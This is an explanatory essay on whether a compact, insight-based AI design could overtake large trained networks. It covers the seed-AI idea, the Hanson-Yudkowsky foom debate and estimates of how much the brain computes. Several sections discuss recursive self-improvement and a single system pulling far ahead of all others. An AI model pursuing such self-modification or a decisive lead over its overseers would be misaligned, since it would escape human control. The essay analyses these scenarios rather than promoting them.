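# Could a compact AI design built on new insights still displace large trained networks?

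## What the question is and where it came from

A compact design is an AI design that needs far less training computation than today's largest models and rests on a few ideas. Many of the people who first wrote about the dangers of advanced AI, in the 1990s and 2000s, expected a compact design with general abilities to come first, and suddenly. Nobody has built one yet. Scaled networks came instead. These are neural networks whose abilities come mainly from very large amounts of training computation and data. Whether a compact design could still overtake them is an open question.

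### Training and computation

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one, engineers run an example through it, measure how far the output is from the right answer, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. They repeat this over a huge number of examples. The resulting skill is stored in billions of weights that no one set by hand.

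A large language model (LLM) is a large neural network that engineers first train to predict human text, one word or word fragment at a time. This stage is a kind of imitation learning, which means learning to reproduce what people said or did in a given situation. In reinforcement learning, the system tries something and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Because this method needs no human examples, it can find strategies that no person has used, but it needs a reliable score and usually a huge number of attempts. LLM developers added reinforcement learning from human ratings to turn text predictors into chatbots, and later used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering.

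Researchers count training computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per weight for each text fragment in the training data. A network with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion fragments would therefore take 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A chip that sustains 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would need about 190 years to do this, and 10,000 such chips would need about a week. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a design that reached the same skill with three orders of magnitude less computation could be trained in a week on ten chips.

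### Seed AI

Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, traces the idea of self-improving software back to the beginnings of computer science. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all such activities could design an even better machine, and so on. Yudkowsky (2013) starts from Good's argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

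"Seed AI" is a narrower idea. Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, claimed the term as his own in the late 1990s. He wrote in a mailing-list message, *Re: seed AI*, that a seed AI understands its own source code and can rewrite it. The entry *Seed AI* on the forum LessWrong adds that such a program would probably start with minimal intelligence and reach human level or beyond by rewriting itself many times.

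The best-known argument over the idea took place in late 2008, when Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated it on a shared blog. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" meant a jump in ability, within weeks or even hours, that leaves one system far ahead of everything else.

Yudkowsky's case starts by distinguishing the basic algorithms of the human brain, which natural selection built, from the knowledge people accumulate by using them. The algorithms have stayed more or less the same for the last ten thousand years, while the knowledge has grown to include methods for acquiring more of it (science is his main example). Farming and science sped up that growth, but people still couldn't rewire their own neurons. An AI could do the equivalent. Suppose its programmers ask it for a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories.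 This is an ordinary programming task, but the AI itself runs on such an algorithm and can replace it with the new one, so it starts the next round of work with a better mind.

Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with a bond. Someone who spends the interest each year collects the same sum every year, and the total grows as *y* = *mt*. If the interest is reinvested, growth depends on what has already accumulated, *dy/dt* = *my*, and the total grows exponentially. He did not think anyone could solve such an equation for a real self-improving AI, but he drew the qualitative conclusion that a self-improvement loop should either stall or grow explosively, because a steady, moderate pace would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

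Yudkowsky gave examples of self-improvement that stalled. A compiler that optimizes its own code gets faster once and then has nothing left to gain. Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, modified some of its own rules of thumb, and even some of the rules for modifying rules, but then stopped improving. Yudkowsky cited evolution and hardware as reasons to expect more from a later system. Human brains are only about three times larger than expected for a primate of our size, and the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it. He concluded that better brain designs had not become harder to find, at least up to the human level. On hardware, he noted that neurons fire perhaps a hundred times a second, while the processors of 2008 ran at two billion cycles a second. He suspected that a medium-sized cluster of computers could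 already support fast, high-grade thought if someone knew what to run on it.

The idea of compactness appears in a list of positions that Yudkowsky stated without defending. He wrote that a well-designed mind should need less sensory data and fewer computing operations than a human one, that intelligence is mostly architecture, and that architecture is mostly deep insights.

### Hanson's objection

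Hanson accepted that evolution is a clumsy designer and that better architectures probably exist. But he replied that this leaves open "the relative contribution of architecture and content in minds", and how easily anyone could find many powerful improvements in a row. If most of a mind's ability comes from what it has learned, even a brilliant new architecture would start without that knowledge and have to catch up.

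Lenat himself had concluded from Eurisko that AI systems learned slowly because they held so little knowledge, so he turned to Cyc, an attempt to enter common sense by hand, statement by statement. Hanson found the diagnosis plausible. He also brought up Douglas Engelbart, who in the 1960s led a team that built computer tools in order to build better computer tools, and who showed the public its first computer mouse in 1968. Although the team was far ahead of its time, its tools did not make it radically productive even at improving tools, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought this was because most tools depend on thousands of small insights, which accumulate across a large community of builders and users. In a 2010 post he compared minds to cities. He argued that nobody expects a theory of cities to make one city suddenly worth vastly more than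 the rest, because how well a city works depends mostly on a great many details.

Yudkowsky dismissed Cyc because he thought its entries were words without understanding. He wrote that one can train a chimpanzee to hold up signs saying that Paris is the capital of France, but one can't explain this to the chimpanzee. He held that intelligence is the ability to learn many things, and that a store of sentences can't replace that ability.

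A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's post *Hard Takeoff* made a third guess, which looks the closest of the three to what happened. The reader suspected that the working code of an AI would be fairly small and already well optimized, and that the mind would grow out of it through some process of learning. If so, the source code would be a poor place to look for the next hundred improvements.

In 2013 Yudkowsky tried to restate the dispute so that evidence could bear on it. He proposed asking about the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much further a system improves when it uses its improved thinking to improve itself. He borrowed the letter *k* from nuclear physics, where it stands for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. The reaction grows if *k* is above one and dies out if it is below one.

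With *k* below one, an AI that puts *w* units of work into itself gets back something like the logarithm of *w*. Using natural logarithms, a million units of work returns about 13.8 units, and adding those to the million raises the next return by only about 0.00001, so reinvestment is pointless. With *k* slightly above one, the world economy speeds up but no single system matters much. Yudkowsky attributed this view to Hanson, but cautioned that Hanson had not confirmed it. With *k* well above one, the first system past the threshold pulls far ahead of the others. Yudkowsky expected this last outcome, but he presented the question as an open problem, and the report contains no measurement of *k* for any AI system.

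### What arrived instead

Scaled networks took over because they kept improving as developers added computation and data, and because the internet supplied far more human text than Cyc's programmers could have typed. The transformer, the network architecture behind today's LLMs, dates from 2017 and suits chips that do many operations in parallel. Good results drew investment, which paid for larger training runs. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person needs. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, a March 2023 model. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put Claude Mythos Preview at no less than 16 hours, the point at which METR stops considering its tasks reliable. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath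 problems rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, on a corrected set, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026).

Content turned out to matter as much as Hanson said in the 2008 debate, but it came from learning and hardly at all from hand-coding, which is roughly what Yudkowsky had said about Cyc. Neither of them put computation at the center. Yudkowsky had described something close to the LLM route among the paths he thought possible. On that path, programmers with only partial insight build a system that does many things well but cannot redesign itself. It already uses huge amounts of hardware, and researchers improve it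 smoothly, perhaps as far as average human ability. He called this less likely than a runaway and conceded that it would count against him to some degree. He ruled out researchers pushing such a system past the level of a very smart human without it gaining any insight into its own workings. The success of scaled networks is therefore evidence against his forecast of the route. It is much weaker evidence about whether a compact design exists, since a method can become dominant by being the first that worked.

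### Four properties that "compact" runs together

People who speak of a small, insight-based AI usually have four properties in mind. It would need little computation to train. It would have a short description, counting the text of the design but not what the system later learns. It would be legible, meaning that people could understand how it reaches its decisions and not only how it was trained. And it could improve itself by rewriting its own method of learning or reasoning. The version Yudkowsky hoped for, built deliberately by programmers with deep insight, would have all four, but existing systems have some without the others.

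| System | Little training computation? | Short description? | Legible? | Rewrites its own design? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | Yes, on most estimates | Yes, if the genome is the description | No | No |
| AlphaZero | No | Yes | No | No |
| Classical chess program | Yes, almost none | Fairly | Yes | No |
| Transformer source code | No, for any leading model | Yes | The code yes, the trained weights no | No |

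The brain uses modest computation compared with a data center, and the genome that specifies it would fit on a memory stick, but no one can work out the brain's design from the genome. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) describes the cortex as about 100 million repeating units, each with six or so layers, and notes that there are dozens of contradictory theories of what the layers do. People learn, but they don't rewrite their own neural algorithms, and Yudkowsky's argument depends on that difference.

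AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, reached superhuman play in chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi in 2017. It started from the rules alone and improved by playing against itself. The method can be written down in a few pages, but running it took thousands of specialized chips and produced a network as hard to interpret as any other. Training greatly improved AlphaZero's play but did not change the learning procedure its programmers had written.

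A classical chess program such as IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is nearly the opposite of a large trained network. Programmers wrote most of its rules for scoring a position, so there was almost nothing to train, and an engineer can trace which moves it considered and why it preferred one. As Yudkowsky put it, Deep Blue searched the raw tree of possible moves, whereas Kasparov searched the regularities of chess in compressed form. Deep Blue therefore needed special hardware to examine enormous numbers of positions during play. A system that was easy to inspect and needed little training existed decades ago, but none of its skill carried over to anything except chess.

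The confusion does the most harm with the transformer. A plain version of its source code runs to a few hundred lines, and a student can read all of it, so in a sense LLMs already have a short description. Nearly the same code can train a toy model on a laptop or, with much extra engineering to spread the work over many chips, a leading model in a data center. The difference lies in computation and data, which a line count does not measure.

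Nothing in the table has the fourth property. LLMs help their developers write code, including code for the next LLM, but this is a less direct form of self-improvement than a program that understands and rewrites itself.

An argument that a design would have one of these properties therefore doesn't show that it would have the others. For example, the brain is good evidence that a general learner can be trained with few resources, but if anything it suggests that such a learner would be hard to interpret.

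### Displacement and absorption

If someone finds a much better learning method, LLMs might lose their place in two different ways. The method might displace them by coming from outside the large laboratories and needing so little hardware that the data centers no longer matter. Or the laboratories might absorb it by running it on the same data centers within months, perhaps with an LLM as one of its parts. A historian of technology would record a new paradigm (a family of AI methods that share one basic learning approach) in both cases, but the cases differ greatly in who would hold the most capable systems.

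*New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that existing AI laboratories would absorb a new method. In the essay's account, most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, which has now been done. A laboratory willing to bet on a method invented in 2030 could therefore give it enough computation for brain-sized models almost at once. The laboratories have little reason to risk a switch while LLMs still improve with more computation. If progress stopped, they would spend a few confused months trying the proposals they already had, and then scaling would resume from where it left off.

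The same essay offers a base rate for the next such discovery. It uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that gives something that has lasted *T* years an even chance of lasting *T* more. In its usual form, the chance of waiting longer than *t* further years is *T*/(*T* + *t*). Nine years have passed since the transformer, which gives a 25% chance of an equally large advance within three years. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which the essay dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% within about five years. Each estimate rests on a single elapsed interval and on a judgment about which discoveries belong on the list. The estimates are a fair response to the assumption that anything needing a new paradigm is decades away, but they have little use beyond that.

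Absorption depends first on how much the new method gains from extra computation. If it keeps improving with more, the owner of a data center overtakes the inventor as soon as the idea leaks out. If it reaches its full strength on a handful of chips, a data center can only run more copies, which is a smaller advantage. Absorption also depends on how quickly the leading project pulls ahead. Yudkowsky's 2013 report sketches two extremes. In one, a project finds an algorithmic improvement that it has not shared, and returns are so steep that a seven-day lead becomes a huge gap. In the other, many similar systems trade improvements and laggards catch up easily. Absorption needs something like the second, or at least enough time for others to copy the method. Yudkowsky leaned toward the first, chiefly because he expected very large returns, so his view on this point depends on his guess about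 *k*.

### Who holds which view

Most people in the field expect LLMs, with improvements, to be enough. Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of those who work on AI alignment, safety and governance see LLMs as on a smooth path to superintelligence. That camp is divided, and *4 Scenarios and 2 Modifiers*, a forum post, separates three possibilities: LLMs are already generally intelligent, they could become so after a sudden jump, or neither is true but they could still automate research on LLMs. Among the doubters, according to the Astral Codex Ten essay, Yann LeCun thinks the first general AI may use deep learning without being an LLM, and Gary Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else. Neither view implies that the successor to LLMs will be compact.

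Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, expects powerful AI to arrive gradually, whichever paradigm produces it. The research organization Forethought models how fast AI systems could improve AI software while the stock of chips stays about the same. That question arises with or without a change of paradigm.

Byrnes makes the fullest current case for a compact design. He expects that LLMs will never reach superintelligence, and that a new paradigm, which he calls brain-like AGI, will reach it with roughly a thousandth of the computation that went into training LLMs in 2022. Unlike Yudkowsky, he does not think that a sudden jump requires a system to rewrite itself. He states in *Foom & Doom 1* that LLMs will fall short, but does not argue for it there. His main evidence that brain-like AGI will succeed with so little computation is the human brain.

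## What the brain's efficiency shows about the room for better learning

A person can learn a language, a trade and a science within a few decades, using a brain that draws about 20 watts. Byrnes and others take this as evidence that far better learning algorithms than today's must exist. By premises, the argument goes:

1. The human brain acquires general skills within a single lifetime.
2. Researchers can estimate, at least roughly, how much computation it performs in that time.
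3. Developers spend far more computation on training an LLM, which still falls short of a person in important ways.
4. So some learning method gets general skills out of far less computation than today's methods need.

The conclusion is only that such a method exists. Someone would still have to find it, and it might run badly on the chips people know how to make. The conclusion depends mostly on the second and third premises, and both rely on numbers that nobody has measured directly.

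### How much the brain computes

Most people in this debate start from Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith asked how many FLOP per second would be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software, and consulted more than 30 experts.

Carlsmith gives most weight to a count of the electrical pulses, or spikes, that arrive at synapses, the connections between neurons. The brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and a typical neuron sends between 0.1 and 1 spike per second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses each second. He allows between 1 and 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each one, so the total is between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

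Another method takes a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, such as the visual cortex, and scales up to the whole brain. Carlsmith treats the result as weak evidence that his range is not much too low. A third method uses physics. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. A joule is enough for at most about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures, so the brain's twenty watts would allow at most about 6 × 10²¹ a second. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, assume roughly ten erasures per FLOP, which would cap the brain at about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second.

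Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough to do what a brain does, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. The minimum could be lower than what the brain uses, because the method that needs the least computation may not resemble the brain's. On the other hand, he assumes that memory and moving data never slow the computer down, and he warns that the experts he talked to may have leaned toward low numbers.

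### A lifetime of computation

A billion seconds is about 32 years. Multiplying Carlsmith's figures by a billion gives the computation in a lifetime of learning, if learning is part of the brain's ordinary activity and takes little extra computation.

For comparison, Byrnes cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that training GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch's largest published estimate for any model is about 5 × 10²⁶. Developers rarely disclose these figures, and newer models may have used more.

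| Brain's speed (FLOP per second) | Lifetime total (FLOP) | GPT-4's training, as a multiple of a lifetime | A 5 × 10²⁶ run, as a multiple of a lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 20 | 500 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 0.2 | 5 |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | 0.00002 | 0.0005 |

At the middle estimate of the brain's speed, the largest run used 500 times as much computation as a human lifetime. GPT-4 used more than a lifetime only if the brain runs below 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, which is inside the range that Carlsmith finds plausible. For the largest run, the threshold is 5 × 10¹⁷, a little above that range. At 10²¹, a lifetime would take 2,000 times as much computation as the largest run, and the comparison would count against there being room for better learning.

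The ratio is also a poor measure of how bad today's algorithms are. It rose 25-fold between the two training runs because developers scaled up training, not because their algorithms got worse. A fair comparison would hold skill constant, which is hard because LLMs and people are good at such different things. People also inherit some learning from evolution, though the genome is too small to hold much of what an adult knows.

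Training and use take much closer amounts of computation for a brain than for an LLM. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, notes that raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times the computation of one year's work by that engineer. Holden Karnofsky, extrapolating from LLMs, had suggested that the same ratio for AI might be several hundred million. Byrnes admits that he has no good explanation for the difference. He mentions the possibility that a brain of our size would ideally go on learning for millions of years, but people die first. He thinks this is partly right but doubts that it explains most of the difference.

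### Energy and data

A brain running at 20 watts for a billion seconds uses 2 × 10¹⁰ joules, or about 5,600 kilowatt-hours. Davidson and colleagues estimate that current chips perform about 10¹³ FLOP per joule. At that rate, a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP uses 5 × 10¹³ joules, 2,500 times as much as the brain.

The brain's 2,500-fold energy advantage depends on both how many operations it does and how much energy each one takes. If the brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, it gets 5 × 10¹³ FLOP from each joule, five times as many as a chip. The factor of 2,500 then splits into 500 from doing fewer operations and 5 from using less energy on each. If the brain does only 10¹³ FLOP per second, it gets 20 times *fewer* operations per joule than a chip, so the same 2,500-fold advantage requires doing 50,000 times fewer operations. Energy use therefore can't show how much room there is for better algorithms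 unless one already knows how much the brain computes.

Energy also matters less commercially than the ratio suggests. Byrnes calculates that electricity for a system drawing 1,000 times the brain's power would cost about $2 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, before cooling. Few employers would refuse to pay that for an AI that could do an engineer's work as well as a person.

The amount of data a learner needs is better evidence about algorithms than the energy it uses, because it doesn't depend on how efficient the hardware is. A 12-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words. Leading LLMs train on tens of trillions of text fragments, over 100,000 times more. The child also gets a constant stream of sights, sounds and physical feedback, which provides some of the meaning of words. But people born blind also learn language and science, so the volume of visual data can't be the main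 explanation for the gap.

Computation can partly stand in for data, however, because a larger network generally learns more from each example. At Carlsmith's middle estimate, a child's brain performs about 4 × 10²³ FLOP by the age of 12, or 4 × 10¹⁵ for each word heard. An LLM trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 30 trillion word fragments uses about 2 × 10¹³ on each. The child therefore uses some 200 times more computation per word than the LLM uses per fragment, although much of that supports seeing, moving and other activities. So the child's huge advantage in data does not imply an equally huge advantage in computation.

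### Would one gaming card be enough?

Byrnes makes the boldest specific estimate in *Foom & Doom 1*, where he guesses that a human-level system thinking at human speed would need about one consumer gaming GPU, a graphics chip also used to run neural networks. He says this holds even for training from scratch, and gives some of his reasoning in a 2023 post.

The post is mainly about running a system, not training one. Byrnes puts a 75% chance on one Nvidia RTX 4090, then a top gaming card, being able to run an AI that does science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. This assumes that people have known how to build such an AI for about three years and have had time to make it efficient. He gets there by taking Carlsmith's synapse count and lowering it at each step:

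- He uses 10¹⁴ synapses, because the figure of 10¹⁵ seems to come from an unexplained number in a talk and from generous rounding.
- He thinks 0.1 spikes per second is closer to the truth than 1, which leaves at most 10¹⁴ spikes at synapses per second.
- He allows one FLOP for each, partly because one account of what a neuron's branches do comes down to simple AND and OR operations.

The total is 10¹⁴ FLOP per second at most, and the card can do 8.3 × 10¹³. Byrnes then says he would be comfortable dividing by another large factor, perhaps 100, because programmers who understood the brain's method could write it directly for a chip instead of simulating neurons. He says he is giving no justification for the 100.

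Training is harder to fit on a single card. A card that only just matches a brain's speed would need about as long to train a brain-like system as a person takes to grow up. Twenty years at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second is 6 × 10²² FLOP, which would take the RTX 4090 about 24 years. Byrnes's figure, a thousandth of the compute used for LLM training in 2022, is lower. A footnote in *Foom & Doom 1* uses GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP as the baseline, so the new design would need 2 × 10²² FLOP, or 7.6 years on one card running at full speed. Another footnote suggests that a single card might take "many months", which is possible only with something like the unexplained factor of 100. Dividing 6 × 10²² FLOP by 100 reduces the training time to about three months.

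According to the same footnote, researchers would more likely use about ten H100s, which are data-center chips. At about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, ten could do 2 × 10²² FLOP in a little over three weeks, close to the couple of weeks that Byrnes expects. At Carlsmith's middle value, twenty years of learning would take the same ten chips two years, or 300 chips about three and a half weeks. So the single card would be enough only if several favorable guesses were all correct. A few hundred chips, far fewer than a large data center holds, would be enough if the middle estimate were correct and the software were as good as the brain's.

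Memory is another weak point. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of information. He reasoned that GPT-3 could shrink to 100 gigabytes and holds perhaps 100 times more facts and grammar of the kind people know than any one person does, so one person's share would take about 1 gigabyte. He then multiplied by ten because this kind of knowledge takes up about a tenth of the cortex. In 2024 he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books. The new limit exceeds the 24 gigabytes of memory on an RTX 4090, although the true figure might still fit.

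Byrnes also conceded that he had been sloppy about the difference between how much a brain has stored and how much it could store. A good learner may need a lot of spare capacity to keep track of hypotheses that mostly turn out to be false. He thinks a finished system could ignore nearly all of this spare capacity, so he left his 75% unchanged. But a system in training can't ignore it, so the correction weakens the claim about training more than the claim about running.

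Other people's guesses vary enormously. The median forecast from 108 people on the forecasting site Metaculus was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second for a human-level system five years after the first one is demonstrated, which is 3,000 times Byrnes's limit. Yudkowsky, by contrast, suggested that a superintelligence could probably write a human-level mind that runs on an Intel 286, a chip from 1982. Byrnes knew of no written argument for this. He doubted it because the chip can address only 16 megabytes of memory, too little for what a person has to know.

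Byrnes worries most that AI researchers will miss some principle that saves the brain several orders of magnitude of computation, and will make up for it with more hardware. A commenter critical of *Foom & Doom 1* similarly expects that early versions of a brain-like method might need 1,000 times more computation than a human brain uses in a lifetime, and that somebody would build useful systems with them on large clusters well before anyone trained a superintelligence on a gaming card. The brain's efficiency is evidence of how efficient such methods could eventually become, but it gives little information about how much computation the first working version would need.

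### Neurons may do more than the count assumes

All these figures assume that a spike at a synapse is equivalent to between one and a hundred operations. Neurons have complicated chemistry, and some neural network models of retinal neurons suggest higher numbers, though Carlsmith treats these models as very weak evidence. If each spike needed 10,000 operations, 10¹⁴ spikes a second would require 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, and the brain's computation over a lifetime would exceed that of the largest training run.

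Byrnes replies that simulating a device takes much more computation than doing the device's job. A laptop can multiply two numbers in a few steps, but simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator as it multiplies them takes orders of magnitude longer. In an update to his 2023 post, he adds the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that generally ran at 3 megahertz. A programmer trying to emulate it perfectly struggled to reach real-time speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, although emulators good enough to play the games had run on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s.

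This is a good reply to anyone who counts every molecule in a neuron, but people who emulate a games console know what it is supposed to do, so they can tell which details to leave out. Nobody can do this for the cortex yet, and some of its chemistry might be part of the learning algorithm.

### Cannell's argument from hardware

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the physical limits of computing, thinks evolution has pushed the brain close to what its hardware allows. If he is right, better hardware explains much of the brain's efficiency that seems to come from a better algorithm. He applies this argument to the gaming card in his comments on Byrnes's post.

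A GPU reaches its top speed only when it multiplies large, full grids of numbers. In the cortex, at least nine out of ten possible local connections are missing, so a GPU that treated the network as a full grid would spend most of its time multiplying by zero. Cannell counts 10¹⁵ connections, mostly zeros, updated 100 times a second, and gets 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, compared with Byrnes's figure of 10¹⁴. The GPU also has to fetch the connection strengths from memory. Cannell estimates that a brain-sized network would need 10¹⁴ bytes per second. An RTX 4090 can move 10¹², so running one brain would take 100 cards.

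If GPUs need 10¹⁷ FLOP per second to match the brain, a lifetime of the brain's computation would take 10²⁶ FLOP on them, a fifth of the compute used in the largest training run. The brain's algorithm could then be excellent and still not yield a compact design on current chips.

Byrnes answers that nobody has to copy the brain synapse by synapse. If a person's knowledge fits into 10 gigabytes, the card can read all of it 100 times a second. Most thoughts probably draw on very little of it, which is why people sometimes need their memory jogged. Cannell objects that using compactly stored information takes a lot of computation. In one compact way of storing a three-dimensional scene, a computer has to use every number in the file to work out a single point, while a larger file organized as a tree lets it find the point in a few steps. He thinks the brain, like the larger file, uses more space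 to save computation.

Byrnes and Cannell tried to test this by comparing the brain with GPT-3. If the brain's layout saves work, the brain should need far fewer operations per thought than GPT-3 needs per fragment of text. Byrnes assumed that a thought takes 0.3 seconds and uses a tenth of the cortex, which gives 3 × 10¹² FLOP, against 3 × 10¹¹ for GPT-3 to process a text fragment and learn from it. On these numbers, GPT-3 is ten times more efficient. Cannell put GPT-3 closer to 8 × 10¹¹ and the brain anywhere from 3 × 10¹¹ to 3 × 10¹², and saw no clear difference. Both calculations treat a fragment of text as equivalent to a thought, so they are weak evidence either way.

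The claim about physical limits is also separate from the claim about GPUs. A limit on energy restricts how many operations a brain can perform per joule, but not how much it learns from each operation, which is what matters for finding a better algorithm. It is also not obvious that the brain is near Landauer's limit, the most basic one. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the brain gets 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule, while Davidson and colleagues put the ceiling for ordinary, non-reversible computing at 3 × 10¹⁹. Sending a pulse along a nerve fiber uses energy without erasing any information, so a brain might be close to the best that nerve tissue can do and still be far from Landauer's limit. Cannell's points about sparse networks and memory are more damaging, because they apply to the chips that people would use. Chips designed for sparse networks would weaken those points, but today's data centers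 mostly use other chips.

### LLMs know far more than any person

No human has read more than a tiny fraction of the text used to train an LLM. Some of the extra training computation goes toward learning about thousands of subjects in dozens of languages, and that part should not be counted as waste.

Cannell therefore compares GPT-3 with only the language areas of the cortex. He estimates that these areas perform 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP over a lifetime, which is 30 to 300 times less than the 3 × 10²³ used to train GPT-3. The brain also learns from far less text. He thinks performance depends mostly on total training computation. In his view, the brain uses its computation to train a very large network on little data, while developers train smaller networks for longer because they have plenty of text but little fast memory. He also cites experiments that found similar patterns of activity in LLMs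 and the brain's language areas.

Byrnes doubts that such similarities prove much. Suppose the visual cortex worked exactly like a convolutional network, which applies the same small filter across a whole image, but scientists had only thought of plainer networks. They would still find similar features in similar layers of the two, and might conclude that the brain was a plain network, missing the part of its design that makes it learn quickly.

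Byrnes's main reply to the point about knowledge is that general intelligence is less about knowing how to do something than about working it out when you don't know. He attributes people's advantage here to differences in the learning algorithm. Alternatively, people may work things out well because decades of varied experience have taught them how, in which case the advantage comes from what they have learned. Byrnes calls this a reasonable hypothesis but thinks it is mostly wrong, and he chooses not to give his reasons. The third premise depends mainly on his view that the advantage comes from the algorithm, which has become harder to defend since 2023 because LLMs now complete much longer tasks without help. The difference in data is still his strongest evidence, since a person can learn a subject even when only a few hundred pages have been written about it.

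### How far above the brain the ceiling might be

The brain is probably not the best possible learner. In February 2025, Davidson and colleagues at Forethought estimated that software could improve by about 13 orders of magnitude before reaching a limit, with a range of 9 to 17, in what they called a rough research note. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (August 2025) gives 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, counted from when AI can fully automate AI research.

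Both estimates start by comparing the compute a future AI would need with the compute used in human learning. Each takes 10²⁴ FLOP for a human lifetime. The February note projects that a model called GPT-6 would need 10²⁹ FLOP, assuming that the jump from GPT-4 matches the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The gap is then five orders of magnitude, if each operation in the AI is as useful as one in the brain. The August paper assumes 10²⁸ FLOP, which gives a gap of four orders of magnitude, and widens this to a range of two to six. With the actual estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the gap would be just under three.

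The second step goes from human learning up to the limit, and Forethought lists the improvements it has in mind:

| Possible improvement on human learning | Guessed gain |
|---|---|
| Much more data for a brain-sized learner | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Studying only relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
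| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
| A better basic learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| Direct communication between copies | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplying the figures together gives a gain of about four orders of magnitude at the low end and about fourteen at the high end. Forethought cut the upper figure to ten because some of the gains probably overlap. The paper acknowledges that nearly every row is a guess and that gains this large would far exceed anything in the historical record.

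Only the first row has a calculation behind it. It uses the Chinchilla scaling result, which says that the best way to use a fixed amount of computation is to train an LLM on about 20 text fragments per weight. If each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses counts as a weight, the brain should receive 2 × 10¹⁵ pieces of data. Forethought assumes that it receives one per second, or about 10⁹ in 30 years. Tamay Besiroglu applied the Chinchilla formula to these numbers and calculated that a better balance of size and data would match the brain's performance with 4.5 orders of magnitude less computation.

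That would be about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-3. If the formula applied literally, an ordinary LLM trained with that little compute would be as capable as a person, which is plainly false. The calculation makes sense only if the brain's learning follows a curve of the same shape as an LLM's but starts from a much better position, and no one has shown that it does. Byrnes thinks the cortex is too different from a transformer for the formula to apply even approximately.

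Forethought interprets the part of its ceiling above human learning as greater ability from the same amount of computation, not the same ability from less. Those gains would make a large data center more powerful, but they are little evidence of how small a human-level system could be. The ceiling therefore doesn't imply that ten orders of magnitude can be taken off the computation in a human lifetime, which would leave 10¹⁴ FLOP and let a gaming card train a human-level mind in just over a second. Only the first two to six orders of magnitude, down to human learning, bear directly on a compact design, and that range corresponds to Carlsmith's uncertainty about the brain.

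## Whether a short design would suffice and whether people could read it

Byrnes expects the successor to LLMs to have a short design and be cheap to train. In *Foom & Doom 1* he describes a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", a learning algorithm that LLMs lack and nobody has discovered yet. He thinks developers are making up for its absence with ever more computation and engineering.

His case again starts from the human brain:

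- The whole design has to fit in the genome, which is rather small.
- The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is more or less the same everywhere and has to learn everything it knows.
- Not much evolution happened between chimpanzees and people.
- One brain design, without modification, invented farming, science, computers and rockets, none of which has much to do with life on the African savannah.

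Evolution can't have given people a special mechanism for rocketry, so they must have developed it using a more general ability. Byrnes thinks that even people who expect very powerful AI underrate what this implies. A person piloting a new kind of remote-controlled robot gets much better within a few hours of practice, without anyone having to run a research project first. He expects a single AI design to be able to do the same.

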